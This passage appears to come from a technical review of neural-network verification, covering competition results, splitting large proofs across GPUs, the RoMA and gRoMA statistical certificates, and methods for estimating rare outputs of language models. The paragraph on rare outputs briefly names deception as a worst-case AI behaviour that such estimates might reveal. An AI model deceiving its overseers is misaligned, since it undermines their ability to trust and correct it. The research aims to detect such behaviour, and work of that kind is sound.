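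| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Binarized traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. αβ-CROWN proved every property of VGG16 but fewer than two thirds of the properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some VGG16 queries let only one pixel change, while the transformer queries let every pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

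The benchmarks' designers selected the problems, so the solved shares are not success rates for typical queries. For the transformers, they removed images that basic bound propagation could easily verify and images on which an attack succeeded. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. This perfect score is weak evidence, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and the transformer benchmark's designers warn that their benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

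One benchmark's designer first ran αβ-CROWN on 60,000 unselected queries, using 10,000 test images for each of six networks. After 1,000 seconds per query, only 5% remained undecided. On CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, widening the network raised the undecided share from 6.6% to 14.3%. With changes of up to 8 steps, widening made no difference. However, the developers had trained all six networks to be certifiably robust, and the two for 8 steps classified only about 57% of ordinary test images correctly.

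Splitting accounts for much of what the best tools prove. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting. It proved 544 properties, compared with αβ-CROWN's 1,982, although it ran on fewer benchmarks. PyRAT, which came third, splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLU units for larger ones, so the sizes of the resulting parts are easy to compute mainly for small networks.

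The overall score of 94% is too high as a measure of quantitative verification, because it includes 1,182 queries in which αβ-CROWN found a failure. Finding a failure rules out R = 1 but doesn't show how common failures are. The failure rate is known exactly only in the 59% of queries where αβ-CROWN proved the property for every input.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Writing the software for a hybrid is therefore probably much easier than it was when Downing and Bultan proposed one in 2023.

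### Distributing a proof across processors

Large networks can also exhaust a GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from large-model training so that αβ-CROWN could split a verification problem across two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the bound calculations among processors. On one very wide layer, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the tested version uses interval arithmetic for some hidden units to avoid sending data between processors. On digit networks, this shifted the output bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and almost 800 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still sound, but the six-layer bounds are almost certainly too loose to prove anything.

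In the second method, fully sharded data parallelism, each processor stores a share of the weights, and the full weights are assembled one layer at a time. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Once the verifier started splitting the problem into parts, the saving was at most about 3%. In one digit network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes that αβ-CROWN keeps for each unit in each part took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to prove a property of a large CIFAR-100 network, but the proof also succeeded on a single processor, without splitting.

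These experiments concern memory, not speed. A verifier could instead divide the region among processors, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave this for future work. By the formula for u, 1,000 processors would make the sound interval about 5.6 times narrower with five features, but only about 1.4 times narrower with 22.

### RoMA and gRoMA

When no exact method can handle a network, the remaining option is a statistical certificate. Some competition tools include this fallback. For example, NNV, which came fifth, has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, according to Ladner and colleagues.

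Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure rate and that developers use two sampling tools to show that they meet it. The first, RoMA, measures robustness around one input:

1. Draw random inputs from the perturbation region and run the network on each.
2. Record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a power transformation.
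4. Fit a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and calculate the probability that the value exceeds a threshold t.

The estimated failure rate is

p ≈ 1 − Φ((t − m)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If m is 0.1, σ is 0.08 and t is 0.5, the estimate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. RoMA could report this after 1,000 samples without a failure, although the zero-failure bound for such a sample is only 0.0046. The additional precision comes entirely from the assumption that the far tail is normal, which 1,000 samples cannot check. If an isolated pocket of failures filled 0.0001 of the region, the sample would miss it 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 350 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow pocket can lead RoMA to certify an unsafe system.

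Earlier tests compared RoMA with Exact Count, which divides the input region until it can decide whether each piece satisfies the property. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes. Exact Count took hours, and on slightly larger problems it reached the 24-hour time limit without finishing. But if "1%" means one percentage point, plain sampling achieves the same accuracy with 26,500 runs, which take less than a second on networks this small.

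In a test on language models with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness accurately (94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%), even though the confidence values were often not normally distributed. However, failures at a rate of 5% or 6% are common enough to count directly, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones. When the values are not normal, Levy and Perl suggest changing the permitted perturbations until they are, for example by replacing typing errors with changes in word meaning. The certificate then covers different inputs from the ones that originally mattered.

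The second tool, gRoMA, applies RoMA to randomly chosen inputs from one class and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. The bound accounts for the random choice of inputs, but not for any error in RoMA's fit of a normal distribution.

Levy and Perl illustrate the process with a car's emergency braking system and a permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they report no measurements. If the limit were 10⁻⁹ per image, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for 99% confidence, even if every RoMA score were perfect. Applying an hourly limit would also require knowing how many images the car processes in an hour and how failures in successive images are related.

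### Rare outputs of language models

Language models are far beyond what any current exact counter can handle, and even yes/no proofs about them are difficult. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token (word fragment) when the numbers that represent a text change slightly. The method multiplies its calculated margins by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it still certified some cases wrongly. A factor of 2 removed every observed error in 150 GPT-2 tests, which is useful but not a proof, and it reduced the certified share from 54% to 40% at one perturbation size.

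In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a rare output occurs. Given a model M, an input distribution D and a target token t, the quantity is

q = Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies small transformers that always output the highest-scoring token, so the only randomness is in the input. q is therefore the same kind of quantity as the failure rate p, with tokens as the classes. The Alignment Research Center, which produced the paper, hopes that such estimates can reduce worst-case behaviour in AI, including deception. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that makes the model misbehave, whereas a probability estimate might reveal a risk without one.

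Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for texts that produce the target token, then reweights them. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal values to estimate the probability of outputs that never appeared in the sample. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu describe an extrapolation method called QLD. It rescales the internal values so that they are uncorrelated, then splits each recorded vector into a component a, in the direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b. It combines every a with every b and counts how many combinations would produce the target. A thousand recorded vectors give a million combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities well below one in a thousand.

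This is accurate if a and b are independent, but being uncorrelated does not guarantee that. Suppose the target token requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a probability of 0.001. QLD estimates q at about 10⁻⁶. Even if a and b are uncorrelated, the true value could be 0.001, if the two unusual values always occur together, or zero, if they never do.

Later work has extended the problem to whole outputs:

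- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event methods from the physical sciences to small models trained on simple stories. It estimates how often they write text with an unusual readability score or an unusual log-probability, and it includes an error analysis.
- Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider the randomness in the model's answers. A harmless-looking answer to a prompt doesn't rule out a harmful one on a later try. At a billion queries a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would occur about a thousand times daily.
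- The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures failures in interpolated versions of a model, where they are common, and extrapolates. If the rate fell from 10% to 1% and then 0.1% in equal steps, and the model of interest were two steps further on, the prediction would be 0.001%. The post notes that this straight line on a logarithmic scale is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

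None of these methods has a sound component, so none gives a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate. Each can return a value near zero for a model that fails more often than that.

### What a partial proof would have to supply

For a proof to improve these estimates, it would have to cover a set of texts whose total probability is known, and the sampler would need a way to draw from the remaining texts. If D chooses each token independently, sets similar to boxes are available. Let A_i be the tokens allowed at position i. The probability of the whole set is then

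Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂) × … × Pr(A_k)

for texts of k tokens. Checking whether a text belongs to the set doesn't require running the model, so the sampler can quickly discard texts that a proof already covers.

Proving that the target token cannot follow certain texts could greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a run produces the target with probability q = 10⁻⁹, plain sampling needs 4.6 billion model runs for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. If a proof ruled out the target for texts that together have 99.9% of the probability, 4.6 million runs on the remaining texts would give the same chance.

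The GPT-2 certificates fall far short of this. Each covers only tiny changes to the representation of a single text, and that neighbourhood probably contains no other real text. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens, so certifying them one at a time would cover almost none of them. A useful proof would have to rule out the target for a broad group of texts at once, such as every text that ends in a particular token.

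In more realistic text, the tokens depend on one another, so the product formula no longer applies. The verifier would then usually have to estimate the size of each proved group by sampling, which would make the final result statistical again.
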